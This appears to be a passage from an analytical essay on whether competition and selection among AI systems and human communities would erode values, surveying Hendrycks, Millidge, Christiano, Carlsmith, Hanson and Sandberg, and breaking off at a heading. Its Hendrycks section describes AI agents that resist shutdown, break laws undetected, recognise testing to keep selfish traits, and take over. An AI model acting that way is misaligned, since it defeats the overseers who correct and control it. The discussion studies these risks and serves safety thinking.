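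All these models also assume that contracts are honoured and nobody steals. A music lover who keeps her share for a thousand years in such a model relies on courts that even the richest trader obeys. The models can predict how shares would change under that kind of enforcement, but not whether it would exist in a world without a dominant power.

### Why selfish AI systems might spread

In the models so far, the gap comes from saving or betting. Hendrycks argues that AI systems would also differ in how fast they spread, and that the fastest-spreading ones would be bad for people.

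He thinks AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions easily. AI agents will vary because armies, firms and individuals want different things from them, and because a varied group usually makes better decisions than a single system. They will resemble their predecessors because developers copy older systems, train new ones on their behaviour, or at least reuse their designs and data. Some will spread more than others because customers prefer them.

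Some traits that help a system spread, such as accuracy, are harmless, but others are not. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so on average it should do better for its owner. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish. He expects millions or billions of AI generations to pass within a human lifetime, which would leave plenty of time for these traits to accumulate.

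Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would also protect people. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, but he thinks people would soon have little to offer much more capable machines. Natural selection can favour helping relatives, but only if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related it is, exceeds what the helper gives up. He points out that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Selection between groups might make AI systems loyal to one another and hostile to outsiders.

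He also considers the hope that smarter machines will be more moral. For that to happen, moral truths must exist, reason must be able to discover them, they must be good for humans, and machines that know them must act on them. He thinks it is foolish to stake the future on all four conditions holding.

His argument is almost entirely verbal. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that such extreme conclusions called for a formal model, of which evolutionary biology and economics have many.

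Part of a model is available in the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection does not need genes. For a trait z and a number of copies w, it is

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance measures how strongly the trait goes with being copied. The other term measures how copies differ from the originals. In his appendix, Hendrycks gives conditions for selection under which copies inherit a trait without any bias, so this term is zero. But developers who retrain misbehaving systems would make it negative, and it could cancel the effect of the covariance.

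Suppose that in each generation lawbreaking systems get 10 per cent more copies than lawful ones. Developers can keep them rare by finding about 9 per cent of them each generation and retraining them to obey the law. If developers find only 5 per cent, lawbreaking systems settle at 45 per cent of the total, and if they find none, lawbreaking systems take over.

Hendrycks's conclusion depends on how much advantage selfish behaviour gives and how often people catch it. Catching 9 per cent might be easy if a generation lasts a year and hard if it lasts a minute. It would also be hard if the systems could tell when someone was testing them, which is one reason he doubts that people can remove selfish traits in training.

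### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also met the conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that AIs will undergo it, and then draws conclusions that are true only of blind selection in the wild.

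One argument starts from Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit small random variations from a few parents. AI development is less Darwinian because developers borrow ideas from one another's systems and make large, deliberate changes. Most importantly, people choose which systems to release, so a system that is bad for its users should do poorly.

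Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He thinks people under competitive pressure mostly select for what helps them compete, so he sees little point in distinguishing this from natural selection. In his view, someone who breeds AI agents to be harmless will lose to someone who doesn't. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and a serious security failure helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades.

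The airline example works partly because the people most at risk are the ones who buy the tickets. Many of the harms that worry Hendrycks would fall on other people, such as a competitor's customers or workers who lose their jobs. Buyers have less reason to punish these harms, which is why factories pollute rivers more readily than they poison their own customers. Regulation can make up for that, as it did for aviation and nuclear power, but only if someone can enforce it against the strongest firms.

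Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes, because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They also grant that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. But they don't think any of this would give AI systems a drive for dominance. They point out that a system that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose.

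They do agree that AI systems which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be very dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats this concession. The disagreement is therefore less about evolution than about whether people will keep control of which systems get copied. Even if people keep that control, selection among the systems' owners continues.

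### How several types can last

The formula for a constant gap always ends in a takeover, but many pairs of competitors in nature coexist. One reason is that they occupy separate niches, living on different resources. Suppose one type could reach a population of 1,000 on its own and another could reach 800. If each individual uses up half as much of the other type's resources as a member of that type does, the standard Lotka–Volterra model of competition settles at 800 of the first type and 400 of the second. The types' growth rates don't affect this result.

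If the overlap rises from a half to nine-tenths, it passes the threshold, which is eight-tenths in this case, and the weaker type dies out. A general-purpose technology could push communities past such a threshold. Fishers and farmers can coexist while fishing nets are useless on land, but AI systems that can fish, farm and do everything else might compete for the same energy and land wherever they are.

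Isolation protects a type without changing how efficient it is. Suppose a people on an island grow 2 per cent a year faster there than outsiders would, and that each year arriving outsiders replace 1 per cent of the islanders. The islanders eventually make up half the island's population. If arrivals replace 2 per cent a year instead, the islanders disappear. Even with perfect isolation, their share of the world's population shrinks if the rest of the world grows faster than they do.

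Frequency-dependent selection can maintain both types even when they live together and use the same resources. Suppose a type's growth advantage over its rival is 1 per cent a year minus 4 per cent times its share of the population. When it is rare, it grows about 1 per cent a year faster. The advantage is zero at a share of 25 per cent and negative above that, so its share falls. If it starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 20 per cent after about 500 years and then slowly approaches 25 per cent. If it starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 30 per cent in about 300 years.

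A small change can end this stability. If a new technology raises the basic advantage from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the type settles at 75 per cent. If it raises the advantage to 4 per cent, the type takes over completely. Whether frequency dependence protects diversity therefore depends on how strong it is compared with other advantages.

Some economic effects slow a leading group without stopping it from taking over. Returns on capital may fall as the savers accumulate more of it, but the spenders own capital too, so their returns also fall. The savers still grow faster, though by a smaller margin, so they take over more slowly. To hold on to their share, the spenders need something that becomes more valuable as they become rarer, such as a skill the savers lack, or allies who join them against whoever is ahead.

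### Can competition create good values?

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that harsh competition produces variety and kindness. He was replying to the worry, familiar from Scott Alexander's essay, that AI systems under intense competition will lose every value except the drive to grow. A great many kinds of plankton live in a nearly uniform ocean, where they compete for light under harsh conditions. If the worry were right, he said, one kind should long ago have replaced all the others.

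Millidge gives several reasons why one species doesn't outcompete all the others. Investing more in any one ability brings diminishing returns, and an organism that uses energy for one thing can't use it for another, so none can be best at everything. New species create opportunities for others. And when one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it. He compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is about to take over.

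He then makes the same argument about human values. Humans and their values evolved under scarcity, so he thinks a model in which scarcity destroys everything of value must be wrong. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Affection helps animals find allies, anger and envy make them punish cheats, and play and curiosity help them learn. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, which spread partly because the societies that held them did well. He doubts Alexander's view that spare resources protect art and leisure. He thinks relaxed competition mostly produces random drift, which rarely leads to anything people value.

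Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and they must be able to gain from working together. They must meet repeatedly, remember one another's behaviour, and communicate well enough to coordinate. There must also be some risk of being cheated, since many values exist to prevent cheating. Agents must have limited ability to calculate, too. People follow rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out in each case whether stealing would benefit them.

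A simple game shows how the conditions about power and repeated meetings interact. Two agents each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. An agent who cheats a cooperator gets 5 points once, and the victim never cooperates again. An agent gets at least as many points on average by cooperating as by cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. But if one agent is so weak that cooperating with it brings the other only 1.1 points a round, that chance must be at least 97.5 per cent for the stronger agent. This illustrates Hendrycks's point about reciprocity, which applies to weak AI systems as much as to people. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models cooperate in such games.

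Millidge doubts that AI systems will meet all his conditions. Some may become much more powerful than others. If they can read one another's code and thoughts, cheating might become impossible, and the values that exist to prevent it might fade. AI systems that care about a single thing for a very long time may have less to trade than humans, who want many things. And systems that can calculate when betrayal would benefit them may have no use for moral rules, even if they conclude that it never would.

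Millidge also thinks that AI systems might cooperate too well for variety to last. Empires have stayed limited partly because rulers can't trust their generals and tax collectors. A ruler who could send out exact copies of itself would not have that problem. Groups of AI systems might then grow into vast combined minds, and Millidge expects the chance of a singleton to rise over time. He hopes that a mind formed by attracting members would reflect all their values. That might be a decent outcome, but it would be pluralism only if the members kept the resources and freedom to live differently.

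### Objections from Millidge's readers

Readers who commented on the published transcript mostly accepted that competition can produce cooperation, but they denied that it would produce anything people should care about.

One reader argued that evolution could have given a tool-using social animal drives as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Affection is one way to keep allies together, but AI systems might do so without anything like it. Another reader compared future AI societies to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements. It is good that corporations do this, but a world of only corporations would be lifeless.

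One reader also questioned whether friendship would still be the best strategy for agents far more capable than humans. Friendship helps animals survive, but agents that can copy themselves and plan carefully might do better without it, cooperating only when it benefits them. This reader argued that only friendship valued for its own sake is worth preserving, because cooperation as a strategy can disappear as soon as circumstances change. Others pointed to how humans treat animals, which suggests that kindness evolved among creatures of similar power and often doesn't extend beyond them.

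A commenter in the thread conceded much of this. They argued that competition can produce good things, as it did in human evolution, but did not claim that it always does. They added that the resulting cooperation need not include humans.

Millidge's argument from human evolution has another weakness. Creatures would probably approve of whatever values evolution gave them, so people's approval of the results of their own evolution is weak evidence that they would like the results of another round. Bostrom distrusts the long record of life on Earth for much the same reason.

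### What nature's variety shows about values

The variety of plankton is good evidence that competition doesn't always leave one winner, but much weaker evidence that many values would survive. Species of plankton differ in their genes and bodies, but selection has shaped them all to leave descendants. An economy with a million kinds of AI system, even one made up of Bostrom's joyless workers, might be just as varied in its jobs and methods while everything in it aimed at growth.

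Variety among species can also last while particular species die out, because new ones replace them. Most species that have ever lived are extinct. This kind of variety might reassure someone who values variety for its own sake, but it would be little comfort to a religious community that wanted to survive.

Plankton also lack a competitor that can enter every niche. Mammals acquired one when humans spread across the world. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the weight of all mammals. Thousands of other mammal species share the rest, and many survive only because people choose to leave them some land. Advanced AI could resemble humans more than plankton in this respect, since its main advantage would be that it can do almost anything. If so, slow-growing communities would need more protection than separate niches can give them.

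## Whether holders of other values can copy the winners' methods

The models of selection usually give each type a fixed growth rate. Unlike a species of plankton, though, a community can decide to grow faster. If the music lovers notice that the savers are overtaking them, they can reinvest their earnings too and postpone their concerts until the competition is over. Their AI systems can run a business as well as the savers' systems can, so the music lovers only have to keep wanting music until then.

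### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, made this argument about space in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling the stars at about the same time. One wants to fill them with happy people, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can send out the same fast, self-copying probes as the second, with an extra instruction to start creating good lives once there is nowhere left to go. The instruction would use a tiny part of each probe's memory, so it would hardly slow the probe down.

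The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, also expected altruistic values to gain influence. That year he also responded to the worry that evolution will eventually replace kindness with self-interest, in an argument that the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) quotes at length in *The Future of Darwinism*. Christiano argued that evolution does not favour self-interest as such, because whatever people want for the distant future, they have reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people will first compete as hard as any rival, to keep the rival from taking over everything, and use their share to make people happy later.

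On this view, selection favours patience. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Similarly, in Blume and Easley's efficient markets, what people like to consume doesn't affect whether they survive.

If the music lovers reinvest everything from the start, while the worshippers and the lovers of wild land keep spending as before, then after 296 years the music lovers and the savers each own just under half the world. But the music lovers have gone without music for three centuries, and if they start spending two-fifths of their income, their share will begin to fall just as it would have at the start. Waiting helps them only if a time comes when further saving no longer wins a larger share. In Shulman's version that time does come, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach.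 If competition never ends, they would have to keep saving forever.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) takes its name from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt a player, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof only rules out a method that would work for the second player but not the first, and it doesn't advise copying an opponent move by move.

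In his starting example, an AI system with goals nobody wants controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system. If each group is as good as the AI system at gaining influence, symmetry suggests that each will end up with as much as the system does, so people will keep 99 per cent.

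The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI system could use to shape the long-run future, a group of similar size has a corresponding strategy that wins about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence whose use the group can decide on later. Christiano doesn't think there is a clean argument for this. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

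Christiano acknowledges that some strategies, such as preferring to do business with people who agree with you, work better the more people share your values. A majority can copy such a strategy from a minority, but not the other way round. This matters a great deal for pluralism because his example has a large human majority facing a small AI faction, whereas the erosion argument is mostly about small communities facing a large one. By year 296, the music lovers could still copy the savers' investments, but not the size of their market or their army. Copying can stop a community's decline but can't easily reverse it, so it works best if the community starts early.

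### What the reply assumes

**AI must serve any values equally well.** Christiano thinks the most important way the assumption could fail is that AI might serve some values better than others. If clever AI systems always ended up trying to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

**Resources must be flexible.** Money can pay for a factory this year and a choir next year, but political influence may be harder to convert. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that help only one side. Land is a harder case for the four communities. The lovers of wild land could grow faster by covering it with solar panels, but they couldn't get the same forest back afterwards. They can't put off pursuing what they value, as people who plan to build a cathedral can.

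**The agents must be patient.** Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan far ahead may survive, but he doubts that patience gives them much advantage. He is unsure how someone who cares about the next million years could displace companies and rich people who are already strategic. Rich egoists will also invest in AI companies, and any who expect to live for billions of years will be as patient as the altruists. He therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value, and expects much of today's altruism to disappear because it comes from feelings that selection may eliminate.

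The reply can still hold despite most of this, since it only requires patient groups to keep their share. But it protects only the values of people who plan far ahead. Someone who gives to hungry strangers on impulse will lose share, even if a patient philanthropist does not.

Tomasik is wary of theoretical arguments on either side, because it is often easy to find convincing ones for opposite conclusions. His default guess is that the long-run mix of selfish and altruistic powers will resemble the mix among today's elites.

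**Values must stay fixed while the agent competes.** Tomasik expects the values of people in 2500 to differ greatly from ours even if selection has little effect on them, because values drift today even though evolutionary pressure on them is weak. Assadi suggests that competing digital minds might lose goals that no longer help them, as whales lost their feet when they no longer needed them.

A postponed goal is slightly more likely to survive than an unused body part such as a whale's foot. If it takes almost no resources to store and does not affect behaviour yet, competitors who lack it gain almost no advantage. But nothing in the competition preserves it either, so the slow conversion that Bostrom described could still erode it. Owners could avoid this by storing their values in an unchanging AI system, provided that they never instruct it to adopt different ones. Assadi points out that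 if the owners' values do change, a later chance to stop competing may come too late, because the people choosing will already want something else.

### Labour, values and the things valued

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. He separates labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today all three are often found in the same person, since many people work to support themselves.

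Advanced AI could separate people's values from their ability to compete. Carlsmith thinks human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive in almost every job, but this doesn't settle whether human values will be uncompetitive too. A music lover's AI system could run companies and fight off rivals, then hand over the proceeds to fund concerts it doesn't need to attend. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and isn't sure that an agent's values separate so neatly from its ability to pursue them.

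If they do separate, good values could still put their holders at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers use "alignment tax" for the extra resources needed to make an AI system pursue the goals its owner intends, and this tax might be higher for some goals than for others. Clicks are easier to measure than goodness, so it might be easier to train a system to maximise clicks. In the four-community case, the savers want to increase a number, which may give them an advantage over people who want beautiful music.

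The other disadvantage comes from the values themselves. An owner who forbids lying leaves even a perfectly obedient system with fewer options, like the law-abiding agent in Hendrycks's example. Better technical alignment would not remove this disadvantage, because the system already does what its owner wants.

Carlsmith thinks this distinction is the cleanest way to state the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment*. It captures a large part of that worry, but the paper also describes people losing power simply because nobody needs their work. That could happen even to people whose values put them at no competitive disadvantage, if they own no capital.

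### Waste that agreements can prevent

Carlsmith also distinguishes competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition that favours particular values. In a race to settle space, rivals might use up vast resources to arrive slightly earlier, though all would rather go slower. In such cases everyone has a reason to want an agreement, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make lasting agreements easier to reach.

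He thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate these cases clearly enough. If all the rats on Alexander's island love art, they could in principle agree to limit their numbers and keep making it. But if one sect really prefers foraging, the others have nothing to offer it that it wants more.

Carlsmith's extreme case is agents with locust-like values, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Over a billion light years, that would put them about 10 million light years ahead. Even an AI system that wanted only paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips than burn it, so it would have a reason to agree to a slower race. Locusts would not have this reason, because they want the burning itself.

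Other groups could copy the locusts, but doing so would often destroy more of what they value than it gained. If burning one galaxy lets a group claim two others that it would otherwise have lost, people who want to fill galaxies with music should burn it too. If burning it wins only half a galaxy, they keep more room for music by refusing, though the locusts then take that half. The locusts' advantage comes from moves that others can make only at a loss, and its size depends on how many such moves there are and how much territory each one wins.

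Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the opponent is a little unfair, because competition might never produce them and it would be astonishing if good values could compete equally with every conceivable set of values. But he thinks competition pushes agents to become more like locusts. A company that starts to value growth for its own sake, rather than for what growth can buy, may gain a competitive advantage. When an audience member pointed out that the first such agents would be only partly locust-like, Carlsmith answered that the same pressure would apply to them.

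Another listener suggested allowing every set of values except the locusts'. This would solve the problem if only locusts had such an advantage. Carlsmith thinks they are the most worrying case but not the only one, and stopping such agents from arising or growing would take a kind of control over everyone that he also finds frightening.

### Costs paid once and costs paid every year

How much a disadvantage matters depends on whether it causes a single loss or slows a community's growth every year. After a single loss, the community can hold its smaller share, but if it keeps growing even slightly more slowly than its competitors, its share shrinks for as long as the competition lasts.

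Present consumption can belong to either category. The spending communities lose almost everything in the original example because they spend two-fifths of their income however rich they become. Suppose instead that they spend a fixed amount each year. In the long run, such a community keeps the following fraction of what it would have had if it had saved everything:

1 − c/(r − g)

Here c is the first year's spending as a fraction of the community's starting wealth, r is the return on capital and g is the yearly growth in spending. If c is 0.02, r is 5 per cent and g is zero, each spending community keeps 60 per cent of what it could have had. If all three spending communities do this, the savers' share levels off at about 36 per cent and each of the others' at about 21 per cent. If spending instead rises by 2 per cent a year, a spending community still keeps a third of what it could have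 had.

This is much cheaper at higher returns. At a return of 50 per cent, a community that holds its spending at the original level keeps 96 per cent. Holding spending level is easier for choirs than for land and armies, whose cost rises with the neighbours' wealth.

Similarly, Christiano expects people who care less about the long run to have less influence on it, which may give AI systems that care more a one-time advantage. A commenter objected that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value. Bostrom makes the same objection to a falling share.

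Pausing to reflect is another one-off loss, though it can be a large one. A community that stops growing for ten years to think about what it wants ends up with 61 per cent as much as a rival that kept growing, assuming an annual return of 5 per cent. If the return is 50 per cent, it ends up with less than 2 per cent as much. Flexible influence is supposed to make this pause unnecessary, since AI systems can gather resources while their owners think. But some questions are urgent, such as whether the AI systems doing the work are suffering. Carlsmith worries that agents who never ask such questions will have an advantage, even if the answer would have horrified them. A commenter on his talk added that people who want to think first could be at a disadvantage in a race to launch space probes.

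Moral constraints on tactics usually put a community at some disadvantage every year. If refusing to lie or exploit people slows its growth by 1 percentage point a year, its share dwindles over centuries. At a tenth of a point, this takes millennia, so a small disadvantage may be harmless if the competition ends soon enough. Honesty can also help a community compete, because people prefer to deal with those they trust. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century, but Carlsmith considers a hundred years too short a record to show which political systems compete best.

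A constraint does more than raise a community's costs when the community opposes the winning method itself. Suppose the cheapest workforce consists of AI systems that suffer. Someone who wants to prevent suffering could count a thousand years of using it as a success only if it later prevented much more suffering than it caused. Someone who thinks causing suffering is always wrong can't use it at all. For people like this, the reply that they can copy the winners fails even if copying would preserve their wealth.

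Christiano suggests that a simple ideology might be easier to spread than a subtle one. It could then keep gaining followers through persuasion, and people with subtler values could not copy this method.

Threats are different because they can take away a large share at once. Christiano imagines that 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 per cent can't usefully make the same threat, because they have far more to lose. This breaks the strategy-stealing assumption, but it does not always hurt pluralism, since a small community may be able to keep its place by making a credible threat. Threats most benefit agents who don't much mind if the world ends.

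People who care about human beings are also easier to threaten. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could release an engineered plague without harming anything it cared about, although it would have its own weak points, such as the infrastructure it runs on. Christiano mentions storing some people and reviving them later as an extreme protection, but he thinks this would almost certainly be unnecessary and that most people would hate it.

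The reply fails if a first strike succeeds. One commenter on Christiano's post compared this to a gunfight, in which the loser learns the winning move too late to use it. Another commenter answered that Christiano's list already covers such cases. Even so, the argument from 99 equal groups works only if the groups survive long enough to use their resources. Even a large majority could lose everything if attackers usually win, though groups that lag behind may have little to fear if defenders have the advantage.

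### What a world of locusts might contain

If locusts won, their world might not be worthless. Carlsmith points out that they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably need to be highly intelligent. They would keep learning, because better knowledge would help them expand.

It is unclear whether the locusts would be conscious. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree, a locust world would contain a lot of consciousness. Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers assumes that such minds can lack consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, though it might accompany agents getting what they want. He doubts that efficiency alone would produce much beauty, since missiles and factories are not especially beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but he doubts that it would include kindness to the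 weak.

The locust world might also be less uniform than the name suggests. In a discussion after the talk, Carlsmith noted that competitiveness is not a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and three strategies can each beat one of the others. Many kinds of locust might therefore keep adapting to one another. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people love and others consider full of suffering. But, as with the plankton, the locusts would differ only in how they grow.

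Carlsmith came to regret the word "locusts", which makes the agents sound like pests before anyone has considered what their lives would be like. He still thinks people should not simply let competition run unrestrained, because the results could plausibly be very bad.

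## Who would win a race to settle space

If the music lovers postpone their concerts to keep up with the savers, the race that matters most to them may be the one to settle space, because space holds nearly everything worth competing for. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that there are about 250 billion stars in our galaxy and about 5 × 10²² in the visible universe.

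Nobody owns the stars yet, which was one of Bostrom's reasons for doubting that property rights would protect slower-growing groups. Even if courts upheld every title deed on Earth forever, the stars would still go to whoever got there first. If the savers took them all, the other three communities could keep all their land and money and still own a negligible share of the total.

### What a launch would take

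Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to start settling the entire reachable universe. An uncrewed machine would land on an asteroid in each target galaxy, build copies of itself and then a factory, and send more copies to the galaxy's other stars. They assume the machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They point to the acorn, which can weigh a single gram and still builds a tree that makes more acorns.

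A fixed launcher would supply a probe's initial speed, so nearly all the probe's mass would be fuel for stopping at its destination. Faster probes need better engines to stop. The launch masses below come from *Eternity in six hours*, and the number of galaxies within reach comes from a summary of it, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking engine | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach |
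|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion |

The number of galaxies a group can reach depends on the speed of its probes, because the universe is expanding and a slow probe never catches up with the more distant galaxies. A group with only fission engines could reach less than 3 per cent of the galaxies open to a group with antimatter engines.

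Nobody knows how to build the machines in these calculations. The calculations assume that people will eventually be able to do on purpose whatever happens in nature, and to automate any task. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their fission engine may be the least cautious part of the design. They also mention a 1980 design for a 500-tonne self-copying probe, based on very conservative assumptions. If their machine had to be that heavy and everything else grew in proportion, the launch would take about 11,000 years of the sun's energy instead of six hours. That would put the launch out of reach for a long time, though 11,000 years is still brief compared with the journey.

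Sending probes may also be easier than deciding what they should do once they arrive. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts that sending them is feasible and takes up the second question. The answer depends on the values of whoever sent them, and perhaps on which values survive the trip.

### Hanson's frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of settler would end up at the edge of a long expansion. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens. In his model, colonies grow at "oases", such as stars, and then launch "seeds" towards oases further out. Colonists choose where to land, how long to grow there, how many seeds to send, and the seeds' speed, toughness and range. The first seed to land on an empty oasis gets it. Hanson thinks it would be hard to enforce a claim against seeds flying at a large fraction of light speed.

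Suppose each hop is 10 light years, seeds fly at 90 per cent of light speed, and a colony grows for 50 years before launching. Each hop then takes 61 years, so the frontier advances at about 16 per cent of light speed. If a colony and its descendants each spend ten more years on music before launching, they advance 14 per cent more slowly. After a thousand hops they are 10,000 years late, and others have already taken every good oasis on the way. Settlers who want anything other than speed drop behind, so the fastest end up at the frontier even if nobody there wanted speed for its own sake at the start.

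Colonies at the frontier use up their resources making seeds. At the highest sustainable speed, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If two survived, the colony could have launched a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and pulled ahead. So almost all the seeds an oasis produces die on the way to the next one.

Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the crossing, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. The tougher seeds would be worth building even if each took hundreds of thousands of times as many resources as an ordinary one.

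Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Frontier settlers would ignore any resource that takes too long to yield a return, which might include most of a star's light. Those who fell behind by accident would keep their ancestors' values, so they would hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build something lasting.

What the first wave of settlers leaves untouched matters for pluralism, because Hanson notes that a slower wave with quite different values might follow and live on it. If the second wave moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume, though that is still a lot of room. But he says he has barely considered such waves, and the later settlers would be safe only while the people ahead of them had no interest in coming back.

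The model also assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion runs long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson leaves coordination between colonies for later research. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that the mix of personalities at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

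There is little evidence to test the model against. It implies that a wall of frontier activity should be visible at some distance, and that debris should lie where the best resources used to be. It also fits the lack of visible alien activity, including a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars that found less than 1 per cent of each star's light being intercepted. But Hanson grants that an empty universe would explain this just as well.

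### Few generations or many

Selection works over many generations, and settling space might take only a few. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that the settlers Hanson describes make short hops, which gives the fastest many rounds in which to win. But if one solar system can send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then settles its own galaxy, the whole expansion takes very few generations. If the probes also copied their instructions faithfully, the values at the far edge would be more or less those of whoever launched them.

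*Relativistic Colonization* argues that a method closer to Hanson's picture is more efficient than launching everything from a single system. Sandberg's calculations partly support this. In one example, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A slower group flying straight there would need 361 years, but it can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for one fast launch. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering energy.

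Probes launched at only half the speed of light also benefit from stopping on the way. If they stop every billion years to launch again, they get 86 per cent further and so reach more than six times the volume. The best strategies therefore add stages, but only a handful, compared with thousands in Hanson's model, so I expect the first launch to matter more than later drift.

### What a head start is worth

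Suppose two groups start from the same place and one is slightly faster. If the slower group launches first, it stays ahead out to a distance L as long as its head start in years is more than

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where L is in light years and v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds as fractions of light speed. Sandberg derives this to show when it pays to wait for a better engine. At speeds of 0.80 and 0.81, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, each year of head start protects the slower group out to about 65 light years. At the density of stars Sandberg uses for our neighbourhood, that is about 4,500 star systems. To hold everything within a billion light years, the slower group would need a head start of about 15 million years.

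A group whose values slow it by 1 per cent could keep a comfortable home region but lose nearly everything else to a faster rival. Cosmic expansion makes this worse, since there are galaxies that only the faster group can ever reach.

The same formula is more favorable to people who want to think before they act. If they wait ten years, they lose the nearest stars, but if they use the time to raise their speed from 0.80 to 0.81 times the speed of light, they overtake the hasty group after about 650 light years. Over a billion light years, a speed increase of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

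They could also launch first and decide later. Forethought imagines probes that build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A probe travelling 650 light years at 0.80 of light speed arrives after about 812 years, while a radio message takes 650, so its owners have about 162 years after launch to decide without delaying it. This doesn't help anyone who is unsure whether to launch at all.

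### Does the richest group take everything?

Faster probes need more energy, so the race favours wealthier groups. Sandberg concludes that if two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins completely. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as its rival and uses its extra energy to make them faster.

In the four-community case, the savers own 29 per cent of all wealth in year 10 and each of the others owns about 24 per cent. If all four launched separately that year, the savers could reach every star first, despite their small lead. If the other three pooled their 71 per cent, they could reach every star before the savers.

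A poorer group could send fewer, faster probes. In Sandberg's simplest calculation, if a group makes half its mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them, the probes reach 87 per cent of light speed. If it makes only a tenth into probes, they reach 99.5 per cent, but there are a fifth as many. A richer rival that expected this could match their speed, so the poorer group would have to surprise its rival or choose its targets at random.

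Probes can also only travel so fast safely. At 94 per cent of light speed, the thin gas between stars strikes a probe with about 150 kilowatts per square metre, and a collision with a dust grain can destroy it. Once both sides reach the practical limit, extra energy no longer gets a probe there earlier. Sandberg compares launching at that point to buying lottery tickets, with each side's chance of winning set by its relative resources. This is much better for minorities, because a group with a tenth of the resources might win about a tenth of the targets instead of none.

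Sandberg disagrees with Hanson about waste, finding that powering even a very fast expansion takes only a tiny share of the resources it can reach. The exception is a race at the speed limit, where rivals could use up any amount of material on extra chances to win. He also warns that groups lose the ability to enforce agreements as they move apart, so bad rules at the start could cause major waste. Using resources too early could reduce their eventual value by a factor of 10³⁰.

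### Holding what you reach

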